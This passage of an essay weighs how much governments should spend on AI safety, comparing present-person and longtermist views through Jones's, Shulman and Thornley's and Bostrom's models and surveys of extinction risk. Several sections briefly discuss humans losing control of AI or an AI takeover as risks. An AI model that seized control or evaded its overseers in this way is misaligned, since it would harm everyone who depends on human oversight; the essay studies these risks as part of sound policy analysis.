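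In his full model, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction, half of which no amount of spending can remove. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did very little to reduce it. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified without placing any value on future generations.

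The figure of 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Someone who gives up 15.8% of $56,000 each year for ten years pays about $88,000. This lowers her chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if she values her life at $10 million, so she should not accept the trade. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft, which compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, and so counts only a tenth of the cost of prevention.

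Correcting for this has the same effect as making the initial risk ten times smaller. The optimal spending under Jones's equation is then zero if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, 8.3% of GDP if it is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. So concern for living people alone still justifies very large spending if those researchers are right, but not if the risk is 1% and spending reduces it as little as Jones thinks.

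He is very pessimistic about what money can do, at least the first few billion dollars. He assumes that spending a full year of America's GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. On that assumption, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would achieve about a twelfth of the risk reduction needed to break even. Real programmes presumably start with the cheapest and most promising work, which the model doesn't specifically account for.

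Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that safety work is far more productive. In Gan's model, an AI company shifts computing power from its customers to safety research while it develops the most advanced systems. When customers give up about two months' worth of services, the chance that humans lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. (Losing control would not necessarily kill everyone.) Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from judgments about risk. Anyone who believed them would want to shift a lot of computing power to safety, whatever they thought about future generations. Because it is so uncertain how well safety work reduces risk, two people who hold the present-person view can disagree more with each other about the right budget than either does with a longtermist.

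### What anyone spends now

Actual spending on AI safety is far below what any of this work recommends, except where it finds that the best amount is zero. Shulman and Thornley say that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, though they cite Ord's estimate for 2020. The package they propose would provide up to $1 billion a year. One percent of American GDP would be about $280 billion.

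More recent figures cover only parts of the total. In February 2026, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government's Alignment Project had over £27 million available for some 60 research projects, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. AI companies' own spending on safety is harder to establish, partly because safety research can also make systems more capable. Gan had to assume a figure for the share of computing power that a company typically devotes to safety, and chose 5%. Gan also cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

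Total investment in AI is far larger. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that AI infrastructure and models will attract about $769 billion in 2026. If safety spending were ten times Shulman and Thornley's ceiling, it would still be only about $1 for every $770 of that investment.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the shortfall in spending "colossal". They calculate that even on very low estimates of the danger, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. That figure is the value of complete safety, which nobody can buy, so it can't serve as a budget. But one can reject the 10% figure and still think present spending is too low. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the next billion dollars would be worth spending if it reduced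 the risk even slightly, and an official who counts only living Americans and a longtermist colleague could both support it.

### Where a longtermist would keep going

The colleague would keep spending long after the American lives saved no longer justified the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies deep underground, permanently cut their residents off from the rest of the world, and train them to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks.

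Some of these measures would save people alive today but cost more than those people would choose to pay. Others are what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for anyone now alive. Their main example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. If a plague killed everyone outside, a refuge for a thousand people would save about one person in eight million. It would hardly be worth building on the present-person view, but to a longtermist those thousand people could matter more than everything else the government had bought.

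The two views can also lead a government to divide a fixed budget differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that such a war ends humanity's prospects for good at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a more efficient way to save people alive today than to protect the distant future. Shulman and Thornley expect a longtermist government to move some money from nuclear weapons to AI and pandemics, even into measures that fail a cost-benefit test. They add that a nuclear war could leave the survivors more exposed to other disasters, which would bring the two budgets closer together.

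Discounting has the opposite effect. At 7% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for little more than a thousandth of a life saved today. So an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give almost no weight to people in the twenty-second century, even if the government formally included them.

### How much safety the extra money buys

Shulman and Thornley argue that these differences matter less than they seem to, because a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. One reason is that the most promising measures, including AI safety research, pass a cost-benefit test anyway. Another is that each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

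In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Suppose that persuading the world's biomedical researchers to work more safely would halve the chance of an outbreak, and that a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 percentage points.

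The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show where a government using a cost-benefit test would stop. Suppose the government can keep buying measures that cost $120 billion each, roughly what Shulman and Thornley expect the observatory to cost over a decade, and that each measure halves the remaining risk. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, as they estimate, the first five measures pass the test and the sixth fails. By then the risk has fallen from 1% to about 0.03%, so a longtermist government could do very little better. Now suppose that only two measures are that cheap and the third costs $1 trillion. The third costs more than it is worth, so the government stops with the risk at 0.25%, which is a third as much risk as the first two measures removed. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion depends on there being plenty of cheap measures, and nobody knows whether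 that is true for AI.

In Jones's model, adding one future generation as large as the present one raises recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and lowers the remaining risk from 0.67% to 0.56%. The first 15.8% of GDP removes a third of a percentage point of risk, and nearly doubling the spending removes only about another tenth of a point. The problem with the units affects how much anyone should spend, but not how much risk a given amount of spending removes.

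This is weak support for Shulman and Thornley, however, because Jones built diminishing returns into his formula and assumed that spending could remove at most half the risk. When he assumes that prevention is less effective, so that a year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk, the spending he recommends for the sake of people alive today eliminates only 15% of it, and a longtermist would want to eliminate most of the rest.

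Safety measures can also make each other more effective. Testing new AI models for dangerous behaviour does little good if nobody has the power to stop a release, and a regulator with that power needs tests to know when to use it. Either measure alone might achieve almost nothing, and whichever is added second would then bring more benefit than the first. If much of AI safety is like this, a government that stops spending too early could miss most of the benefit.

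Even a small amount of extra safety can matter a lot to a longtermist. Removing the last 0.03% in the example would save about 2.5 million living people in expectation, plus about 30 billion future lives on the lower of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the future population. Shulman and Thornley may well be right that most of the achievable reduction in risk comes from measures that living people would want for themselves. A longtermist can accept this and still think the remaining reduction is worth more than anything else a government could buy.

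### Five dollars a head

Shulman and Thornley propose to fund some of that remainder on the basis of what they call altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments rather than to protect themselves. They think governments should count this in cost-benefit analysis, and there is precedent for doing so. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

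If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each towards pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think that is enough to build extensive refuges, and it is more than their package provides for AI. They want longtermists to persuade people to contribute more, and they see some encouragement in surveys. In one, the proportion of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

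In return, they ask longtermists to commit to this standard in politics and never press governments to go beyond it. They fear that people will otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to use the state to burden the living for small benefits to future generations. The proposal is a bargain between people who still disagree. Someone who holds the present-person view has no reason of her own to pay for a refuge, but she can agree that her neighbours' wishes count and that $5 a head is a small price for a government that takes catastrophes seriously.

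Ord objected that longtermism needn't lead to extreme sacrifices. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and also that there are limits on what a government may force people to give up for others. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on reducing existential risk. He had suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term, and he didn't think that was very different from the paper's $400 billion. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or repellent.

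Thornley answered that he and Shulman meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which depends on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He said other arguments may avoid extreme demands, but they don't establish how much a government measure must reduce risk for each billion dollars it costs. He also pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years, so it comes to at most 0.2% of American GDP a year, well below Ord's 1%. He conceded that people could use longtermist arguments to win support for measures, but maintained that cost-benefit analysis should decide which ones a government funds.

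Ord said that this brought their views close together. They still disagreed about whether a government may do more than its citizens are willing to pay for. Ord had pointed out that people often admire leaders for acting before the public is ready, such as by ending slavery. Thornley answered that there would be something wrong with a government doing more than its citizens would pay for, even if it could succeed. Ord agreed about policies that impose extreme costs for a very slight reduction in risk, but he wasn't sure that Thornley was right in general.

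## Very long lives for people now alive

Shulman, Thornley and Jones all assume normal lifespans when they put a monetary value on lives. The average American in Jones's model is about 40, so she would lose perhaps another four decades of life to extinction. If medicine could stop her ageing, she might lose centuries, and anyone who counts only people alive today would have far more reason to prevent extinction. But she would also have a strong reason to want that medicine soon, and advanced AI may be the quickest way to get it.

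*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper on the consequences of delaying new technology, considers the view that only existing people count. This view gives little reason to care about the distant future if none of them will live to see it. If some of them might, extinction could deprive them of vastly more than a few decades of life. Slow progress could deprive them of just as much, because they would die before life-extending technology arrived. On this view, safety and speed both matter, and pursuing one can mean giving up some of the other.

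### Life after the next hundred years

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a person's own interests can lie mainly in the far future, which they take to begin 100 years from now. Prudential longtermism is true of someone if our actions affect her expected wellbeing mainly through what happens after that date. In the weak form, the far future matters more to her than the next century does, and in the strong form it matters so much more that we can often ignore the next century.

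A modest chance of stopping ageing is enough for the weak form. In 2019, about 0.13% of Americans aged 30 died within a year. Someone who faced that risk every year, however old she became, would live another 770 years on average, about 94 of them within the next century and 676 after it. She would have a 27% chance of living another 1,000 years. Without a treatment that stops ageing, she could expect another 50 years. If the treatment has an 8% chance of working for her, she can expect about 54 years of life within the next century and 54 after it. If the chance is any higher, most of her expected life lies in the far future.

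These are averages, and with an 8% chance she will still probably die at an ordinary age. They also show only when most of her expected years would come, so we can learn little from them about how to make those years better now. But we can influence whether she lives to see them, which depends on whether humanity avoids extinction and whether the treatment arrives before she dies. Both may be settled in the next few decades.

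Stopping ageing isn't enough for the strong form, because people would still die in accidents. Gustafsson and Kosonen require 10,000 times as many expected years after the first century as within it, which would take a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less. So they turn to uploading, which means scanning someone's brain and simulating it on a computer. A computer could run many simulations from one scan, and each might continue that person's life in whatever way matters to them.

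How much she gains from having many successors depends on whether we add their good years together. Suppose she can have one simulated successor who enjoys four good years, or two who enjoy three each. Adding the years favors two successors, six to four. Someone might object that she should treat the second option as an even chance of becoming either successor, which is worth only three years. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply by starting with the single successor and adding a second who has one good year, which can hardly be worse for her. Then they take one year from the first successor and give the second two more, which looks like an improvement and leaves both with three years. By the same reasoning, a vast number of simulations in the far future could outweigh everything in her biological life.

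For this to work, the simulations have to be conscious, and uploading has to preserve whatever matters in survival. Gustafsson and Kosonen, who don't claim that any of these technologies is likely, think a small chance is enough because the benefit would be so large. Many people distrust that kind of reasoning when longtermists apply it to future generations, and they will probably distrust it here too.

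The weak form assumes much less but still has practical consequences. People who accept it would want to reduce existential risk, like other longtermists. But Gustafsson and Kosonen expect them to also spend more on life extension and take greater existential risks with AI, since faster AI progress plausibly makes the medicine more likely to arrive in time.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom makes the same trade-off explicit with a simple model in which we launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has another 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. The launch also has some probability,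 x, of killing everyone immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version also allows life to get better or worse. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life in each case. If the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. People can then expect q0/m0 years of life, adjusted for quality, if nobody launches, and (1 − x) × q1/m1 if somebody does. The second figure is larger when

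x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If superintelligence makes life longer but no better, the fraction is 40/1,400 and the threshold is 97%. If it adds just 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop, the fraction is 40/60 and the threshold falls to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67%. Even 33% is several times the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the survey Jones cites.

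The result looks less strange because everyone in the model who forgoes superintelligence also dies, only later. For this reason, Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation. But average life expectancy can favour very bad bets. Launching superintelligence with a 96% chance of extinction still raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

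Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept such a risk, although he heads his tables of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". The model compares only life expectancies. It leaves out how much people value the extra years, who gets them, and the possibility of waiting for a safer system. He adds several of these later, and says that even then his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

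### 170,000 deaths a day

Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, is a large part of the case for hurrying. The harm from a day's delay depends on how many of these deaths a successful superintelligence would prevent, and how soon.

Under the model's assumptions, superintelligence would prevent about nine in ten of today's deaths. Eight billion people with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would still suffer nearly 6 million deaths a year, mostly from accidents and violence. This estimate is probably too optimistic for the first years. Many people now die of things that doctors already know how to prevent, such as malaria, for lack of a few thousand dollars' worth of nets and medicine. A superintelligence could help them by making everyone richer or running health services better, but a laboratory discovery alone would not be enough.

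New treatments would also take time to reach people. Suppose they arrive everywhere 15 years after the launch. People who die during those 15 years would die whether the launch came this year or next, so they lose nothing if it is postponed by a year. But the treatments would also arrive a year later, and the people who die in that extra year would miss treatments they could otherwise have had. A slow rollout therefore changes who is harmed by the delay without much reducing the harm. The chance that the launch goes wrong does reduce the expected harm, since a failed launch would never have brought the treatments.

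Bostrom's model doesn't quite match his own death toll. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 2.5% risk of death each year. With eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. In reality, most people face a low risk for decades and a high one near the end of life. Assuming a constant risk doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on life expectancy. But it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, which matters when deciding how long to wait.

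### Whether the medicine would arrive

Bostrom says that superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to "full youthful vigor". He cites his own 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Robert Freitas's 1999 book on nanomedicine, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. All three are arguments about what future technology could do, rather than evidence from treatments that have made people live longer.

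Researchers on ageing disagree about how close such treatments are. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a 2020 review by Partridge and colleagues as an optimistic account of recent advances, and say that the research may soon move from animals to human trials. They also cite a 2015 article by Eileen Crimmins, who is less hopeful and thinks that treatment may have to begin at a very young age. They note that it may then already be too late for anyone old enough to read their chapter.

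Crimmins was writing about medicine that human researchers could foresee. A superintelligence might find ways to repair old bodies as well as to keep young ones from ageing, though nobody can confirm or rule this out in advance. Some obstacles also don't depend on intelligence. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then have to spread around the world. A more capable system could design better trials, but finding out whether the patients lived longer would still take time.

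Changing the assumptions in the go/no-go model one at a time shows how much these doubts matter. The first and fifth rows are Bostrom's own cases, and the other rows apply the same comparison.

| What a successful launch does for people now alive | Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years for everyone, starting at once | 97% |
| 770 more years, using Gustafsson and Kosonen's death rate | 95% |
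| 1,400 more years, but the treatment takes 20 years to arrive | 95% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 more years, otherwise no change | 77% |
| 20 extra years for everyone | 33% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 more years, otherwise no change | 25% |

The threshold hardly changes if the treatment takes a long time to arrive, and it stays high even if there is considerable doubt about whether the treatment will work. Crimmins's doubts might suggest a treatment that works only for the youngest tenth of the population. The average gain would then be roughly the same as with a 10% chance for everyone, but nine people in ten would gain nothing.

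The last row is the most revealing. Suppose the chance of extinction is just under 25% and the chance of the medicine is 1%. A person who takes this gamble has about one chance in four of dying immediately, almost three in four of living as long as she would have anyway, and less than one in a hundred of living for centuries. Her life expectancy goes up slightly, but hardly anybody would accept. The gamble looks good because the calculation values 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40, so the more important question is whether they are worth that much to her.

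### What the extra centuries are worth

Most people don't value their remaining years in that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Economists describe this as diminishing value, meaning that ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. At a typical rate of decline, which Bostrom takes from studies in health economics, living 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the go/no-go threshold falls only from 97% to 93%.

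This probably doesn't capture how cautious people are. At the same rate of decline, someone with 40 years left should be willing to flip a coin between dying today and living just over 100 more years. Some people might, but surely a great many would refuse. The studies covered lives of ordinary length, so applying their results to a thousand years requires a lot of faith in the formula.

Discounting the future makes a much bigger difference. If we care 3% less about each successive year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400-year life is then worth only about 1.8 times the 40-year one, and the threshold falls to 44%. Adding diminishing value lowers it to about 35%. But a person may have no good reason to discount her own future like this. Sidgwick, Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit all objected to caring less about something merely because it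 happens later.

A better reason to care less about the distant future may be that we will have changed so much by then. A woman of 30 shares most of her memories, plans and attachments with herself at 31, but she might share almost none with whoever carries on her life at 900. On one view, what matters in survival is this direct connection, so the centuries after she has forgotten her present life do her present self no good. On Jeff McMahan's less severe view, if what matters links her at 30 to herself at 60, and her at 60 to herself at 90, then it also links her at 30 to herself at 90 to some extent. The link can grow very weak, but it never quite disappears.

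Gustafsson and Kosonen work out what follows if the link weakens by the same proportion every year. Let w be the share that survives from one year to the next, and u the wellbeing in each year. The value to her now of a life that never ends is then

u × w / (1 − w)

which is a finite sum. If 99% survives each year, 37% is left after a century and less than 1% after five centuries, and an endless life is worth only 99 years at full strength. The go/no-go threshold falls to about 69%. For a single very long simulation to satisfy the strong form of prudential longtermism, each year would have to preserve 99.9999% of the year before, which explains why Gustafsson and Kosonen need many copies. This kind of discounting escapes the usual objection, because it depends on a real change in the person and not simply on the date.

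Others, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, suspect that an extremely long life would eventually become boring. Temkin says he has listened to his favourite rock music so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he try new music. That seems a fair answer for at least the first few centuries, though it is untested.

The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, would change the result most. On this view, it is unfortunate to die before about 70, but people who live much longer aren't significantly better off, because they have already had a full life. This differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, everyone would be entitled to 500 years on the fair innings view, but the full cup view would still count a life as full at about 70.

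Extra centuries would then be worth almost nothing to an average person in her early thirties with 40 years left. If superintelligence made those 40 years twice as good, she should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, and if it made them no better, she should accept none. The young would lose most from a failed launch because they have more of a normal lifespan left to live, while people over 70 would have little to lose either way. Bostrom agrees that anyone who took this view should want to wait significantly longer.

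But he thinks they would be making a mistake. Old age now usually brings illness, pain and loneliness, and often the deaths of friends, so it isn't surprising that many people don't want much more of it. If medicine restored their health and their friends were still around, there would be no obvious reason for life to stop being worth having at 70. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to have excellent health for the rest of it. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to trade.

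This is good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70. If people in hospital at 85 want nearly every month they can get, their cups are not full. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a healthy person's nine-hundredth year, which no patient in the study had any reason to think about. Someone could reject the full cup view and still think that a few extra decades matter far more than the centuries after them.

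Most of these adjustments lower the threshold but leave it well above the risk that AI researchers typically estimate. Unless years past 70 add no value to a life, or life-extending medicine is very unlikely, a person who counts only the living has a strong reason to want superintelligence eventually, even at a risk of 5% or 10%. How soon she should want it depends on how quickly the risk would fall if we waited.

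### Closer on the stakes, further apart on speed

The prospect of long lives brings the present-person view closer to longtermism in one respect, the amount of life that extinction would destroy. If eight billion people would each have lived another 40 years, they would lose 320 billion years of life to extinction tomorrow. If they would each have lived another 1,400, they would lose about 11 trillion. The lower of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10¹⁴ future lives, comes to about 7,300 trillion years at today's life expectancy. Long lives therefore reduce the ratio between the two losses from about 23,000:1 to about 650:1. The gap remains enormous on their higher estimates.

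Even this smaller change could matter for budgets. Suppose somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do, and that it will end ageing if it doesn't kill us. Each percentage point of extinction risk then reduces the average living person's life expectancy by 14 years instead of about five months. An official who counts only people alive today should be willing to keep funding safety research well past the point where she would otherwise stop. But if she discounts the future at 3% a year, each point of risk matters less than twice as much as it would with current lifespans, and her budget would change far less.

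The same 1,400 years also make delay much worse for people alive today, because someone who dies a year before the treatment arrives loses centuries of life. A longtermist still loses little by waiting, so the more valuable long life is to people alive today, the harder it is for them to be as patient.

Bostrom's work shows how much can depend on whose losses we count. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, describes the 2026 paper as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He reads it as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom took the impersonal view when he argued in 2003 for accepting long delays, so a person could accept both papers and still have to decide how much weight to give each paper's view.

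The case for speed also depends on superintelligence offering by far the best chance of a very long life. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that people who care only about the living should become afraid of extinction again as soon as society has a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means. By launching, they could then lose centuries of life they might otherwise have had. If people had an even chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, the go/no-go threshold would fall from 97% to 49%, even if superintelligence were certain to deliver those years. If they had a 10% chance without it and only a 20% chance with it, the threshold would be 44%.

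Ordinary research on ageing could therefore make the two views easier to reconcile. Bostrom imagines that we become confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, without help from superintelligence. Most people now alive could then wait 50 years for a safe launch, and fewer would die during that wait than would die in ten years today. A longtermist who cares little whether anyone now living reaches 150 might still want to fund that research, because it would give everyone else a reason to be patient.

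## When the probability of catastrophe is low

Most people who say the choice of view makes no practical difference also think the danger is large. Nanda said in 2022 that a 1% chance of extinction would be enough for him, but his own estimate was 10–20%. The Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* supports work on AI risk without relying on future lives, mostly because the danger seems "really, really big and really, really neglected", but expresses less confidence that anyone should work on such risks if they were very small. This hesitation makes sense on the present-person view, because a small risk threatens few living people in expectation, but a longtermist has much less reason to share it.

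### What the estimates count

Current estimates range from under 2% to about 50%, partly because people are estimating different things. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. The median answer to the main question about catastrophe was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

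The question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. A researcher who expects AI to take control and keep everyone comfortable could therefore answer 10% while thinking extinction very unlikely. The answers date from December 2024, and the organisers suspect that they heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

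The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Their median for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least 820 million people but could leave most of humanity alive, so the chance that AI kills everyone within five years must be lower. The survey asked only about deaths, so a takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count.

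Estimates are much higher when less damage counts as a catastrophe. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030, with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses enough to count as catastrophic.

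Some well-known safety researchers give higher figures for extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares our chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report on a series of interviews, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

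| Who | What the figure covers | By when | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
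| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Nanda | Extinction | No date given | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving | Extinction | No date given | About 50% | SMARTmania |

The three named researchers aren't representative of their field. The nonprofit that ran the interviews found people through its own contacts, and it admits that safety staff are over-represented. Some recent warnings don't give a numerical probability. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. However, people might survive a loss of control.

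By November 2026 the warnings had become more urgent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most influential new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Even most people who fear an AI takeover expected extreme danger in a few years, not within months.

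The probability of catastrophe could still be low. Anyone who trusts the expert panel and expects slow progress should put the chance of sudden extinction this century below 2%.

### Twenty per cent and one per cent

Suppose we could remove the whole risk of catastrophe by waiting. With 8.2 billion people alive, removing a 20% risk would save 1.64 billion of them in expectation, about as many as die from all causes in 26 years. Removing a 1% risk would save 82 million, about as many as die in 16 months. Someone who counts only people alive today, and simply compares numbers of deaths, would therefore wait up to 26 years to remove the 20% risk and up to 16 months to remove the 1% risk.

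This calculation assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths at once. It almost certainly wouldn't, so these figures overstate the harm of delay. But a slower or less effective treatment would lengthen both waits in much the same proportion, and the wait for a 1% risk would still be about a twentieth as long.

For a longtermist, a much smaller reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. If civilisation could last a million years, the delay loses about a millionth of that time, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points. On the present-person view, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points.

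A longtermist also has to consider other catastrophes that could happen before superintelligence arrives. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% a century, or about 0.03% a year. If superintelligence would end that danger as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lose, in expectation, about 0.03% of the future's value. That is hundreds of times more than the value lost just by starting a year later. The last column of the table includes this background risk.

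| Risk that waiting would remove | Longest worthwhile wait, counting deaths among people now alive | For a longtermist, if only time is lost | For a longtermist, with a 3% risk per century from pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 years | 200,000 years | About 730 years |
| 5% | 6.6 years | 50,000 years | About 170 years |
| 1% | 16 months | 10,000 years | 33 years |
| 0.1% | 48 days | 1,000 years | 3 years |

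Nobody should take the longest of these waits literally, but the overall pattern matters. A person who counts only people alive today would wait a generation if the probability of catastrophe were 20%, but would hardly be willing to wait for the next model if it were 1%. A longtermist would accept a delay of decades in either case, and would start to hurry only if the AI risk that waiting could remove were about as small as the dangers of waiting.

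### What a year or a dollar can change

The example optimistically assumes that waiting removes all of the risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% and a year of extra work would lower it only to 19.9%. That would save 8.2 million people in expectation, while about 62 million would die during the year. Now suppose that the risk is 1% and a year of extra work would remove it completely, saving 82 million people in expectation. A longtermist would accept the delay in both cases, but on the present-person view we should accept it only in the second, even though the risk is lower there.

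A person's estimate of the danger doesn't determine how fast they want AI to develop. About half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. But Portfolio reports that 34% of those asked said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than now over the next five years, and 34% said slower.

A low risk limits how many lives safety spending can save, because spending can't remove more risk than there is. If $10 billion of safety research removed a tenth of the risk, then at a risk of 20% it would save an expected 164 million people alive today, for about $60 each. At 1% it would save 8.2 million for about $1,200 each, and at 0.1% it would save 820,000 for about $12,000 each.

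Lifland made an estimate of this kind in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*. He began with an old figure from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. He wasn't sure whether this meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and chose the first as more reasonable. He also guessed that the spending would last 30 years. If the total risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, spending $3 billion would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million people alive today in expectation, at $375 each. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost would be under $40 each.

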